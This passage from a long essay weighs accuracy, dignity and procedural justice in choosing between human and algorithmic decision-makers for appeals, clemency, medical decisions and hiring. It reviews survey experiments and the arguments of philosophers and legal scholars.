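*Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024) describes a larger experiment that did involve criminal justice. About 9,000 Americans each compared ten pairs of decision-makers, either for bank loans or for releasing defendants before trial. For each decision-maker in the trial scenario, a table gave the rate of crime by defendants it had mistakenly released and the percentages of white and minority defendants it had wrongly kept in jail. Bansak and Paulson drew these figures at random from the same ranges for humans and algorithms, so neither had an advantage on average.

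In the version comparing a judge with an algorithm, 1,567 respondents chose the judge about 54 per cent of the time and the algorithm about 46. A majority would have chosen an algorithm whose crime rate was at least eight points lower than that of an otherwise identical judge. Bansak and Paulson describe the preference for humans as small to moderate and conclude that better performance can outweigh it. That is true, but eight points is a large difference, and a public that chose this way would accept noticeably more crime to keep a human judge.

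These choices were closely linked to respondents' beliefs about how humans and algorithms perform in the real world. About 40 per cent thought humans were both fairer and better at keeping crime down, and this group chose the judge 63 per cent of the time. About a third thought the same of algorithms, and they chose the algorithm 56 per cent of the time.

The accuracy view predicts this pattern, except that the respondents had the relevant performance figures in front of them, so their general beliefs about humans and algorithms should no longer have mattered. Perhaps they didn't trust the figures, which would be a reasonable response to a table in an online survey. Or perhaps they liked one of the two for other reasons and then credited it with better performance. Bansak and Paulson hadn't planned this comparison, and it can't separate these explanations. Political party also made a difference,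 with Republicans choosing the judge 12.7 points more often than the algorithm and Democrats 4.5 points more often.

A smaller experiment about transplants found that telling people computers perform better may not be enough to change their preference. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are a poor match for them swap donors with one another. Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018), in *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?*, asked 177 people whether a human or a computer should decide which patients take part in each round, gave them a short article to read, and asked again. Some versions of the article added that computers were believed to achieve higher success rates than humans. That sentence did not produce a significant shift in answers on its own, but it did when the article also mentioned that some exchanges already used computers.

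Even the article with neither sentence moved people towards the computer. Each version had only about 44 readers, and the result for the success claim only just missed significance (p = 0.062), so the experiment can't show that people ignore performance. But it suggests that learning what the computer would do can reassure people as much as hearing that it does the job better. Someone who has never heard of a kidney exchange may imagine a machine deciding who deserves to live, when much of the work is finding compatible pairs.

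### Preferring a doctor who may be biased

Some people seem to prefer a human even when they think the human is worse in an important way. For *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Rojahn, Palu and colleagues (2023) surveyed 203 Americans in March 2021. The respondents strongly preferred to have human professionals make medical decisions, although they thought humans were more likely than AI to make culturally biased ones.

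Bias is only one source of error, so this does not refute the accuracy view. A patient may suspect her doctor of prejudice and still think he is much more likely than an algorithm to notice that something is wrong with her. Patients who don't expect the prejudice to affect them may not count it as a fault. In Bansak and Paulson's experiment, no reduction in the gap between white and minority defendants would have been enough to win the algorithm majority support, although about a quarter of respondents called fairness their top priority. So people may accept that algorithms are less biased but give this little weight. The survey was also small and predated ChatGPT.

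Another of its results is harder to explain as a judgement about accuracy. The respondents expected AI to improve medical treatment, more so in the distant future than immediately. Yet they were more comfortable with a human reading their medical records than with an AI doing so, even when asked about a time 100 years from now. Doubts about today's technology can't be the only reason. But the question was about reading private records, and a person can dislike a machine doing that without minding a machine making the diagnosis.

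Rojahn and colleagues also describe an experiment by Juravle and colleagues that tested the effect of performance more directly. Participants imagined getting a first diagnosis and then a second one, from either a doctor or an AI. They trusted the doctor more, and telling them that the AI outperformed the doctor made little difference. Their trust in the AI's diagnosis rose when a doctor confirmed it, but their trust in the doctor's diagnosis hardly changed when the AI confirmed it. If they had accepted that the AI was the better diagnostician, its agreement should have reassured them at least as much as the doctor's.

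Defenders of the accuracy view can reply that these participants were still mistaken about accuracy and just harder to persuade. They may be right, but no result could count against the view if defenders assume that anyone who changes their mind has learned the algorithm is more accurate and anyone who doesn't is being stubborn. To test the view properly, researchers would need to ask participants afterwards whether they now believed the human or the algorithm was more accurate. Those who named the algorithm and still chose the human would have some other reason. The answer may also depend on the task, since better performance did persuade people in Rolison and colleagues' study of scarce healthcare.

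### What accuracy means when a court decides

The decision in an appeal depends partly on what the law requires and whether following it would be just. No later fact can settle those questions in the way that a patient's death can show whether a prognosis was right. People who know everything about a case can still disagree about the answers.

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges a simulated appeal based on a war crimes case. They varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with a precedent, an earlier ruling that courts are normally supposed to follow. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more, but it had no detectable effect, while the rate at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. The judges' written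 reasons discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention what the defendant was like.

Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, compared 31 judges with 91 students from leading law schools. Unlike the judges, the students followed the law and were not swayed by sympathy. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which decided as the students had.

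Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of their paper that another language model drafted and they edited, lists some of their attempts. They prompted GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. Its responses mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

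GPT-4o was more accurate than 31 federal judges, if accuracy means applying the law as it stands, but Posner and Saran don't conclude that it was the better judge. *Cyber-U*, an August 2025 column by Norton and Rapoport, a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, quotes two of Posner and Saran's arguments. One is that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result, which makes their apparent weakness a strength. The other is that GPT-4o decided much as students do, and hardly anyone thinks students would make better judges than professionals.

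The comparison with students is weaker than it sounds, because students may be better than judges at applying a precedent to a set of facts even if they lack the experience to run a trial or notice when a witness is hiding something. A judge might learn from years on the bench when a rule leads to injustice, but she might also learn that nobody will notice if she follows her sympathies, as long as her written opinion talks about precedent. Norton says "I will hold my nose and do it" when the law forces her to create a bad precedent, so she doesn't claim a general freedom to depart from the law.

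Judges may not usually follow their sympathies. The war crimes result comes from about eight judges for each version of the case, so it may not apply to other kinds of case. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. They found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did. If neither explains the decisions, the judges' differing legal philosophies or simple inconsistency could, and an appellant would have reason to worry about either.

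Posner has since tested more technical questions. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he described an experiment about which state's or country's law should govern a dispute. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. Within law, the accuracy view is strongest on technical questions like this one. A judge who misreads a rule about jurisdiction has simply made a mistake, and a prisoner who loses his appeal because of a similar mistake about a filing deadline has gained nothing from having a human judge.

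Often nobody can tell whether an unexpected decision shows wisdom or carelessness. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), researchers at Duke and Sungkyunkwan universities trained a separate machine-learning model on each judge's decisions to see whether facts such as age, charge and criminal history could explain them. If those facts do explain a judge's decisions, the judge is already following something like a formula, and a defendant who insists on a human to get individual attention may get less of it than he expects. If they don't, the judge may have noticed something important that is missing from the court's data, or may just be erratic.

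When there is no right answer, researchers sometimes use the judges themselves as the standard. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences from several language models with the judges' average sentence. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did. The paper takes this as a sign that, with suitable prompts, language models can be more accurate than human judges.

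This view has some merit. Suppose three judges would give the same man 4, 8 and 12 years, and a model gives him 8, their average. If the right sentence is 8 years, the model is exactly right and the judges are wrong by 2.7 years on average. If the right sentence is 4 years, the model is wrong by 4 years, and so are the judges on average. Whatever the right sentence is, a model that matches the judges' average will have an error no larger than the judges' average error.

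But a model can come closer to the judges' average than they typically do and still be less accurate, if the judges as a group are too harsh. If their average is 8 years and the model gives 10, it is only 2 years from the average. If the right sentence is 4 years, however, the model is wrong by 6 years and the judges by only 4. The method also can't help with the choice between death and life imprisonment, which have no average.

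When a prisoner asks for mercy, there may be no factual mistake for a more accurate reviewer to find. Posner still wants human judges when the arguments are evenly balanced. He told the audience at his lecture, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." A coin is no more accurate when a person flips it, so he must want a human there for some reason other than accuracy.

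## The view that a human decision is owed out of respect

One such reason is respect. If an algorithm rules that a prisoner should die, the state may have wronged him even if the ruling is correct, because no person took responsibility for deciding about his life. Philosophers and lawyers who hold this view differ over the details, but their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A grave decision about someone should treat them as a person whose life matters as much as anyone else's.
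2. It does so only if whoever makes it grasps what it means to suffer the result, and answers for it.
3. An algorithm can't grasp what it means to suffer anything, and can't answer for what it does.
4. So an algorithm that makes a grave decision about someone fails to treat them with respect, however accurate it is.

Suppose a panel of judges and an algorithm would give the same ruling in every appeal. Someone who accepts the argument from respect would still want the judges, while someone who cares only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer them and might choose the algorithm because it is cheaper.

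The argument is about deciding what should happen to a person, so it has little bearing on how anyone arrives at a prognosis. A patient could accept an estimate from PiPS-B that she has weeks to live and still insist that a doctor, not a computer, discuss with her whether to stop chemotherapy. The argument applies more directly to decisions about appeals, clemency or the withdrawal of treatment.

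### What respect is supposed to require

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka bases her version of this view on recognition respect, a term the philosopher Stephen Darwall introduced in 1977. It means the respect people deserve simply because they are people, as opposed to the admiration they earn. A murderer who has earned no admiration still deserves recognition respect.

In Susienka's view, someone facing life in prison, or losing cover for a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what is at stake for them and who tells them the result. She calls this bearing the moral weight. Judges and doctors have a particular duty to bear it, because a judge owes justice to this defendant and a doctor owes care to this patient. A doctor who tells a patient "the system recommends stopping treatment" has reported a conclusion without making it her own. Much of the writing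 on AI and responsibility asks whom to blame when a machine makes a mistake, but Susienka thinks a person should bear the moral weight even when the machine is right.

She also argues that a defendant deserves a judgement about his own case, and that an algorithm can only provide information about people like him, because probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". This goes too far. A patient with a 30 per cent chance of living two months can't know whether she will be alive then, but she would be foolish to make the plans she would make with a 90 per cent chance. Doctors, too, judge a patient partly by thinking of similar ones.

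Susienka thinks that handing grave decisions to algorithms also harms the people who used to make them. Judges who apply a law to one person after another have to keep asking whether the law is right. The US Supreme Court justice Harry Blackmun is a good example, though Susienka doesn't use it. He voted to uphold death penalty laws in the 1970s. In 1994, after more than twenty years of capital cases, he wrote that he would no longer "tinker with the machinery of death". An algorithm trained on his earlier votes would have gone on upholding sentences. This is a good reason for a society to keep human judges, but it may not matter much to the prisoner whose appeal is being decided.

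Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, asks what people would lose if algorithms replaced appeal judges. One loss is the judge's real reasons for the ruling, which matter most to the view that people want reasons and a hearing. Another is what he calls answerability. A judge can ask whether she should apply the law at all. If she applies it, she commits herself to the law and to her ruling as what the law requires, so a prisoner who appeals to her can hold her to both. An algorithm can't make these commitments. Tasioulas points out that a litigant can value having an answerable judge even while thinking the ruling is badly wrong.

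Tasioulas accepts that there is always someone to answer for an algorithm, because people choose its training data, design it and install it in the court. But he thinks this responsibility is different in kind from a judge's. In his view, a judge answers to each defendant for the decision in that defendant's case, while the designers answer for a whole system to everyone it affects and may not have foreseen any particular ruling.

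The last loss Tasioulas describes is reciprocity. A judge and a defendant are both working out what the same law requires of them, and a trial brings their reasoning together. He compares this with the two kinds of doctor in Plato's *Laws*. The doctor who treats free citizens talks to his patients, learns from them and persuades them to accept the treatment. The doctor who treats slaves prescribes without explanation and hurries off to the next patient.

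Tasioulas also quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami on the criminal offenders she has worked with. Dhami would prefer an algorithm herself, but she reports that the offenders prefer a human judge, even knowing that the judge might make more errors: "They want that human touch." This would be algorithm aversion in the strict sense, among people with far more at stake than most survey respondents. But it is one psychologist's remark, without figures, and offenders who accept that a judge might make more errors may still doubt that he does.

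In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be subject to judgement themselves. A juror who convicts a man of murder knows that she could one day be tried by a jury that includes him or someone like him. This makes the verdict part of how a community governs itself. An algorithm cannot be tried under the laws it applies. They conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges once robots also stand trial.

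Their version depends mainly on the judge's position, so it avoids the question of how anyone could tell whether a judge felt the weight of a decision. But it is unclear how likely the reversal of roles has to be. An appeal court judge is much less likely than most people to face a murder charge, and a youth court judge can no longer be a child defendant. If the reversal only has to be possible, it seems a weak bond between a judge and the man whose death sentence she upholds.

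The idea fits dying patients better, because every doctor will die and many will hear a prognosis of their own. But sharing this fate hasn't made doctors good at talking about it. For example, a 63-year-old man complained that nobody dared tell him how long he had.

### Mercy

Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court whom Tasioulas cites, has described a common fear that algorithms in court would be unable to depart from the law to avoid an injustice, or to respond to pleas for mercy. Lawyers call departing from the law to avoid an injustice equity. Suppose the law prescribes death for everyone involved in a robbery in which someone dies, and one of the robbers is a 19-year-old lookout who didn't know his friends had a gun. A judge who spares him as a matter of equity thinks he doesn't deserve the penalty. Mercy is harder to explain, because the prisoner may deserve the full penalty. A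 governor might spare a murderer because the man is dying of cancer or has spent twenty years teaching other prisoners to read.

Part of the case for giving this power to a person is practical. Nobody can list in advance every fact that might justify leniency, so somebody has to notice such facts when they turn up. This is a strong objection to an algorithm that applies fixed rules, but a weaker one to a language model, which can read a prisoner's letters and respond to details its designers never thought of. GPT-4o dismissed sympathetic facts in Posner and Saran's experiment, but that was one older model, and a developer could train another to give them more weight.

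The other part concerns what mercy is. A governor who spares a prisoner gives up, for the prisoner's sake, the power to let the execution go ahead. An algorithm can recommend the same outcome, but it gives up no power and isn't acting for anyone's sake.

Tasioulas points out that legal rules can themselves be merciful, as when sentencing guidelines treat an offender's repentance as a reason for leniency. An algorithm that applied these guidelines would shorten some sentences, but any mercy would come from the people who wrote the guidelines. Similarly, when a parking machine gives drivers ten free minutes, any generosity comes from the council that set it up.

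It is hard to say how much a prisoner would lose if a rule spared him rather than a person, since he is alive either way. Players in the punishment game seemed to value a person's decision to be lenient, but the alternative was a computer's random pick, so the finding may not apply to leniency by rule, which isn't random.

Some philosophers distrust mercy. Kant thought that sparing offenders was, with a few narrow exceptions, the greatest injustice. If two prisoners have equally good grounds for mercy and the governor spares only one, the other seems to have a legitimate complaint, which a consistent algorithm would avoid. Tasioulas replies that departing from a rule need not be arbitrary, because there can be good reasons for it, which a good judge will follow. But if those reasons apply to every similar prisoner, an algorithm could in principle learn to follow them too. The case for a governor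 would then depend entirely on whether it matters that a person grants the mercy.

American law provides some evidence that it matters who or what decides. Governors have almost complete freedom over clemency, but in *Ohio Adult Parole Authority v. Woodard* (1998), four Supreme Court justices suggested that courts might have to intervene if an official decided a plea by flipping a coin. A fair coin would spare half the prisoners, far more than most governors do, so the objection can't be harshness. The justices seem to have thought that a prisoner who asks for his life is owed somebody's attention. An algorithm that reads every page of his plea is much better than a coin, but on the dignity view it still doesn't give him that attention.

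### Whether people feel less respected by a machine

Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Medical AI and human dignity*, tested how people's sense of being treated with dignity depends on who or what makes a decision about them. They recruited 743 North American adults and excluded 265 who failed at least two of four attention checks. The remaining 478 each imagined being the patient in two or three short cases, which produced 1,191 sets of answers. Either "a human healthcare professional" or "an AI healthcare app" made the decision. In some cases the decision-maker diagnosed, or failed to diagnose, an anxiety disorder, an eye disease or skin cancer. In others the decision-maker gave or refused the patient a kidney or a ventilator.

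The researchers counted a diagnosis as a good outcome because it explained the patient's symptoms. Participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 5, how respectfully the decision-maker had treated them and how much it had dehumanised them, for instance by treating them like an object.

| Decision | Respect, human | Respect, AI | Dehumanised, human | Dehumanised, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis made | 3.69 | 3.39 | 2.50 | 3.17 |
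| No diagnosis made | 3.55 | 3.14 | 2.78 | 3.26 |
| Kidney or ventilator given | 3.55 | 3.37 | 2.62 | 3.31 |
| Kidney or ventilator refused | 3.06 | 2.80 | 3.01 | 3.52 |

Participants felt more dehumanised by the AI than by a human in all four situations. They also felt less respected by the AI when it made a diagnosis or failed to, but the differences in respect were not significant in decisions about kidneys and ventilators. In those decisions, the outcome affected respect more than who decided. Getting the kidney or ventilator raised the respect score by 0.49 points when a human decided and by 0.57 when the AI did, while replacing the AI with a human raised it by 0.18 to 0.26.

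This is a problem for the view that a human decision matters more as the stakes rise, because a refusal was most likely to kill the patient in the kidney and ventilator cases. But diagnosis and allocation also differ in other ways. A doctor who examines a patient is already paying attention to her, whereas someone who allocates ventilators may never meet her. In their written comments, participants mentioned respectful treatment much more often after a diagnosis than after a decision about a kidney or ventilator.

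The scores for dehumanisation fit the dignity argument better. Participants felt more dehumanised by an AI that gave them a kidney or ventilator (3.31) than by a human who refused them one (3.01). If real patients reacted the same way, some would feel treated as objects by a machine that had saved their lives.

Formosa and colleagues use the phrase "human bias" for a preference for the human that remains when the outcome is the same. They didn't show that this preference was a mistake or that respect explains it. The cases included no information about how often either decision-maker was right, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know which one participants thought was more accurate. One participant wrote "I would not trust an app to diagnose such a serious problem", which sounds like a doubt about accuracy.

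The word "app" may also have made a difference, because many people associate apps with counting steps or ordering food, and this one was being compared with a trained professional. "A real doctor should determine that, not an app", wrote someone the AI had refused. A hospital's own system, with a record of performance to show patients, might have done better.

Some participants thought that a machine could neither respect nor disrespect them. One wrote, "AI has no feelings so there is no dignity or respect involved". Susienka would say that this absence of respect is what is wrong with letting a machine decide, whereas someone else might feel that there is nobody to take offence at.

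### The case against a general right

European law already gives people a limited right to refuse fully automated decisions. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq concludes that none of the moral principles he examines would justify a general right of this kind against the state. These are accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the idea that the state owes people a reasoned decision about their own case, and the wider effects on society.

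Huq distrusts arguments that rest on the word "dignity" alone. He cites a survey of US Supreme Court opinions in which the justices used the word in five senses: an institution's status, equality, liberty, personal integrity and collective virtue. Unless a writer explains which sense is at stake, almost any complaint about a machine can be called a complaint about dignity. Susienka deliberately keeps the concept broad, which leaves her open to this criticism, but her central claim is a more specific one about what respect requires of a judge, and a reader can reject it without first deciding what dignity means.

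Huq also doubts that people have a strong interest in taking part in a decision when doing so won't affect the result. American defendants have a right to choose their own lawyer even if that lawyer gets them no better outcome, but Huq thinks the law protects the choice of a representative more than personal involvement. He points out that defendants with a lawyer mostly take part through someone else, and that those who represent themselves have to follow strict formal rules.

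This is a good reply to someone who thinks every defendant must speak for himself, but a weaker one to Tasioulas, who is concerned with the person listening. A prisoner who stays silent while his lawyer argues still has human judges who must answer for their ruling.

As an alternative, Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, one that meets standards of fair procedure, privacy and equality. A defendant refused bail by an algorithm could then challenge the algorithm's quality, but couldn't demand that a person decide instead. For tasks that humans and machines can both perform, Huq thinks the machine will often make fewer mistakes. If its mistakes fall more heavily on one race, going back to human judges may produce the same inequality with more mistakes overall.

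His case against a general right doesn't support letting algorithms decide on executions. He thinks the state should use machines mainly where it makes many similar decisions and has good records of past ones, as with bail and welfare benefits, and should not use them for decisions that involve morally charged judgements. A plea for clemency is about as clear an example of such a decision as any. Susienka names him among the advocates of a right to a human decision, when in fact he concludes the opposite. Even so, the two might well agree about a condemned prisoner.

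Huq and Susienka would agree for different reasons, though. Huq bases the limits on what the technology can do. If a machine could one day make moral judgements well, his reason for excluding it would presumably disappear, whereas Susienka would still want a person to decide.

### When the human shows no respect

Human decision-makers often fall far short of showing the respect that people are owed under the dignity argument. A governor may refuse clemency after glancing at a summary, and a doctor may use vague phrases to avoid being direct. The slaves' doctor in Plato, who gives his patients no explanation, is another example. In the healthcare experiment, one participant complained of having been "treated as a number in an equation" by a human decision-maker.

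Tasioulas replies that human judges could at least do better, and that this gives people a kind of hope that would be out of place with a machine. That possibility matters if people can act on it. A campaign can shame a governor into reading a petition, and voters can remove him if he won't. But a prisoner whose governor never reads petitions and never will is already being shown no respect, so he loses none when an algorithm takes over the decision.

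So the dignity argument supports a right to have one's case decided by a person who attends to it. This is much more demanding than requiring only that a person decide, and courts with too many cases would struggle to provide it. Tasioulas mentions backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. Leaving someone in prison for years because no judge has time for him is hardly respectful either. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be better than a long delay, but she fears that a state which relies on it will stop hiring and training judges.

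A decision-maker can also handle a decision badly because they feel its weight. Susienka writes that a life-changing decision about another person "ought not leave us cold". Julia Smith, the doctor who didn't raise resuscitation with her patient for fear of scaring her, was not cold, but a more detached doctor might have shown the patient more respect by asking what she wanted.

Susienka wouldn't stop people from having an AI judge if they wanted one, for instance because their country's courts had a history of treating people like them unfairly. This seems right, since a person can usually give up something that others owe him. Her argument therefore supports a right to insist on a human judge, but gives the state no reason to impose one on a prisoner who would rather have the algorithm.

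### When the human makes more mistakes

Executing an innocent man is the greatest indignity a court can inflict on him. In the invented example of 2,000 appeals, a human hearing would lower each innocent prisoner's chance of staying alive by 15 percentage points. He might reasonably feel that the best way to respect him would be to find out that he is innocent.

Neither Tasioulas nor Susienka denies this. Both accept that other benefits can sometimes outweigh the loss of a human decision, but they don't say how large those benefits would have to be. For an innocent prisoner who cares only about surviving and about having a human decide, the human is the better choice only if:

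value of a human decision > (algorithm's chance of freeing him − human's chance of freeing him) × value of staying alive

Suppose an innocent man facing execution values a human decision at a hundredth of the value of staying alive, which is a generous estimate. He should then choose the judges only if the algorithm's chance of freeing him is less than one percentage point higher than theirs. Respect is therefore a good enough reason to choose the judges when the two are about equally accurate, or when nobody knows which is better, but not when the algorithm is clearly better at finding innocent people.

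For appeals, the state could avoid most of this conflict by letting either the judges or the algorithm overturn a conviction, since no prisoner would then die because of the algorithm's decision alone. Some innocent prisoners might feel dehumanised if the algorithm freed them, as participants did when the AI gave them a ventilator, but few would rather stay in prison.

There is no equally safe arrangement for decisions about life support. If an algorithm could only recommend continuing treatment, and a human had to make every decision to stop, a patient who would have hated being on a ventilator might spend weeks on one while her doctor hesitated. By dying with dignity, people often mean dying without needless pain and in the way they would have chosen. A patient who understands dignity this way has reason to want the decision made by the person or algorithm most likely to get her wishes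 right.

### Feeling disrespected and being disrespected

Surveys and experiments can show that many people feel insulted when a machine makes the decision, but a feeling can be common and still be unjustified. Many white patients in the segregated American South would have felt insulted if a Black doctor had treated them. The doctor would not have disrespected them, and the number of patients who felt insulted would not have been evidence that he did. If people object to algorithms only because of a similar reaction to something unfamiliar, they may get over it.

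Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that respect depends partly on shared customs. Nearly everyone would take a text message saying that their father had died as a sign that nobody cared enough to call. A hospital that knows this and sends one anyway treats the family with disrespect, even though texting the news is not wrong in itself and might reach them sooner than a phone call. A court that lets a computer reject a prisoner's last appeal may express the same indifference, whatever its officials feel.

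This reply has some force now, while many people say they want a human to decide. But customs change, and people who grow up with accurate, courteous machines may not find a computed ruling dismissive. A defender who relies on custom would then have to drop the objection. Susienka wouldn't have to, because she thinks an algorithm can't give recognition respect at all. For the same reason, she can't use people's present feelings as proof that she is right.

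People can also feel respected when they aren't. Participants in the earlier trial experiment trusted a robot judge that simulated empathy as much as they trusted a human one. A state could use such a judge to make condemned prisoners feel that someone had understood them, even though nobody had. Susienka worries that people will mistake such machines for beings capable of recognition. If she is right about what respect requires, the state would be both deceiving these prisoners and failing to respect them, and researchers could not detect either wrong by surveying how the prisoners felt.

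## The view that people want reasons and a hearing

On this view, people want a human to decide because only humans have ever given them a hearing and an explanation, and they would accept a machine that gave them both. A condemned prisoner, for example, may not mind whether his judge can feel for him, as long as the judge listens to his side and tells him why he lost.

The idea comes from research on procedural justice, which concerns the fairness of how someone reaches a decision rather than the fairness of the result. In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker argued that people want a say because it gives them some control over the outcome. The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler later argued that having a say also affects how people see their own standing, because an authority that listens to them treats them as full members of the community.

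These explanations lead to different predictions about how people respond to having a say that can't change the outcome. In a 1990 experiment, Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley let some students comment on a work target before the experimenter set it, let others comment only afterwards, and gave the rest no say. Students who commented beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who commented too late to change the target still thought it fairer than those with no say did.

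Giving people reasons also helps. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) summarises research which found that the people who demand reasons are often those who lost, and that they accept specific reasons more readily than vague ones. People who believe a court treated them fairly are more likely to accept its ruling and, according to Tyler, to obey the law.

Acceptance of a ruling is more useful to the court than to a man it is about to execute. A fair hearing may help someone who loses a dispute with a neighbour to live with the ruling, but a condemned man wants a hearing mainly because it might change the result.

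If people distrust machines' decisions because they want a hearing and reasons, they should trust a machine that offers both more than one that offers neither. A stronger prediction of this view is that people should have no preference between a human and a machine that offer the same hearing and the same reasons.

### A hearing before an algorithm

Chen and colleagues tested both predictions in two experiments with American adults. Participants read about a man called John Smith, and the decision always went against him. In the first experiment, with 1,710 participants, he failed to get a refund for a $2,500 camera, failed to get bail on a drugs charge, or got the maximum sentence of 15 years for a robbery in which a bank teller died of a heart attack.

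The researchers randomly varied three other features of the story. Either a human or an algorithm made the decision, and the story described each as highly competent. John either had a hearing or didn't. At a hearing before an algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the story said the algorithm could then assess his credibility and emotions. Finally, the decision was either interpretable, meaning it followed a flowchart anyone could use to work out how much each factor had mattered, or too complex to describe in simple terms.

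Participants rated the human's procedure 0.47 points fairer than the algorithm's on a scale from 1 to 7. A hearing and an interpretable decision each raised the rating by about 0.3 points. The gap between human and algorithm was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the prison sentence. The differences between these three gaps were not statistically significant, so the experiment can't show whether the gap grows with the stakes.

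The second experiment had 5,086 participants and used only the bail story. The overall gap was 0.58 points. The table gives the average ratings implied by Chen and colleagues' statistical estimates.

| Procedure | Human judge | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 | 0.52 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 | 0.65 |
| Not interpretable | 4.60 | 4.06 | 0.54 |
| Interpretable | 4.94 | 4.32 | 0.62 |

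The weaker prediction was right, because people thought the algorithm was fairer when it held a hearing and when they could follow its decision. But the human judge gained at least as much from the same improvements, so the gap between them was no smaller when both held a hearing than when neither did. The stronger prediction was therefore wrong, and people who preferred the human must have had some other reason.

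Chen and colleagues instead emphasise that an algorithm that held a hearing and gave an interpretable decision seemed about as fair as a human judge who did neither. If the two effects simply add up, the algorithm and the judge would each score about 4.4. Chen and colleagues at one point describe this as a result about sentencing, but their second experiment covered only bail.

This comparison is fairly realistic for a prisoner asking for clemency, since a governor may decide without hearing him or explaining why. An algorithm that gave the prisoner a hearing and reasons might seem as fair to the public as that governor, though the governor could regain the advantage by giving them too.

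People may also value a hearing less when a machine conducts it. In the first experiment, a hearing added 0.47 points for the human and 0.13 for the algorithm, and in the second, 0.36 and 0.23. Neither difference was significant, but both were in the same direction. The experiments took place in 2020 and 2021, before most people had talked to a computer that could hold a conversation, and the computer in the story only transcribed what John said. A language model that asked him questions might do better.

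Chen and colleagues asked participants what else they thought of the decision-maker to find out what explained the gap. Their analysis attributed 29 per cent of the gap to beliefs about accuracy and 27 per cent to beliefs about whether the decision-maker had considered all the relevant facts. It attributed another 12 per cent to doubts that the decision-maker understood John's perspective, and only 2 per cent to doubts that John had a good chance to put his case.

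These figures support the accuracy view more than the view that people want a hearing. But a litigant who wants a hearing usually wants the judge to consider all the relevant facts, so the 27 per cent could support either view. The analysis also depends on a strong assumption that Chen and colleagues acknowledge they can't test. And participants answered these questions after rating the procedure's fairness, so those who had already rated the algorithm less fair may then have found fault with everything about it.

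### Whether people want an appeal only to correct mistakes

In John's story, people judged a stranger's case. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers which of two hiring systems they would rather be evaluated by. Hiring is not a matter of life and death, but the experiment separated two reasons for wanting an appeal that are hard to tell apart in court. People may want an appeal because it corrects mistakes, or they may value it whether or not it does.

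Each job seeker made eight choices. The systems varied at random in the share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 per cent), in who made the final decision, and in four other features. The table shows how much more often people chose a system with each feature.

| Feature | Increase in choices (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30 to 10 per cent | 28.5 |
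| A human makes the final decision, instead of AI alone | 27.2 |
| A human reviews a rejection if the applicant appeals | 15.6 |
| The applicant can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| The applicant gets a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Someone independent audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

If applicants wanted an appeal only to correct mistakes, its value to them would be roughly:

value of an appeal = chance of a wrongful rejection × chance that the appeal corrects it × value of correcting it

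An appeal should then be worth three times as much when the system wrongly rejects 30 per cent of qualified applicants as when it wrongly rejects 10 per cent. Its effect averaged 15.6 points, so it should have risen from about 8 points to about 23. But it hardly changed, and Wang and colleagues could rule out a change of more than 3 points in either direction.

They take this as evidence against the simple account that people value appeals because they correct errors, and as consistent with people valuing procedure partly for its own sake. However, the descriptions didn't say how often appeals succeeded, so applicants may have doubted that an appeal would work in a company that made so many mistakes. Some may also have counted an available appeal in a system's favour without thinking about how likely they were to need it.

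The value people placed on a human decision-maker didn't rise with the AI's error rate either. It was about the same at 10 and 20 per cent and somewhat lower at 30. People also slightly preferred a human who decided on every application after getting the AI's suggestions to one who saw only the applications the AI had passed. Only the first could approve someone the AI would have rejected, but the preference was no stronger when the AI made more mistakes.

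The experiment can't show whether people would accept an appeal to a machine, because every appeal went to a human. A machine could explain a decision by itself, but an explanation counted for less than half as much as having a human decide. So in hiring, at least, an explanation doesn't seem to make up for not having a human decide.

It is harder to say what this means for a death sentence. A rejected job applicant can try another employer, but an innocent prisoner appeals almost entirely to get the mistake corrected. Wang and colleagues say researchers still need to test cases in which people can't go elsewhere.

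### Three things people call an explanation

A person who asks for an explanation of a decision could want an account of how it was reached, an argument that it was right, or an answer to their own objection. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, distinguishes the first two, which she calls explanation as description and explanation as justification. The flowchart in John's story showed only how the judge had reached the decision.

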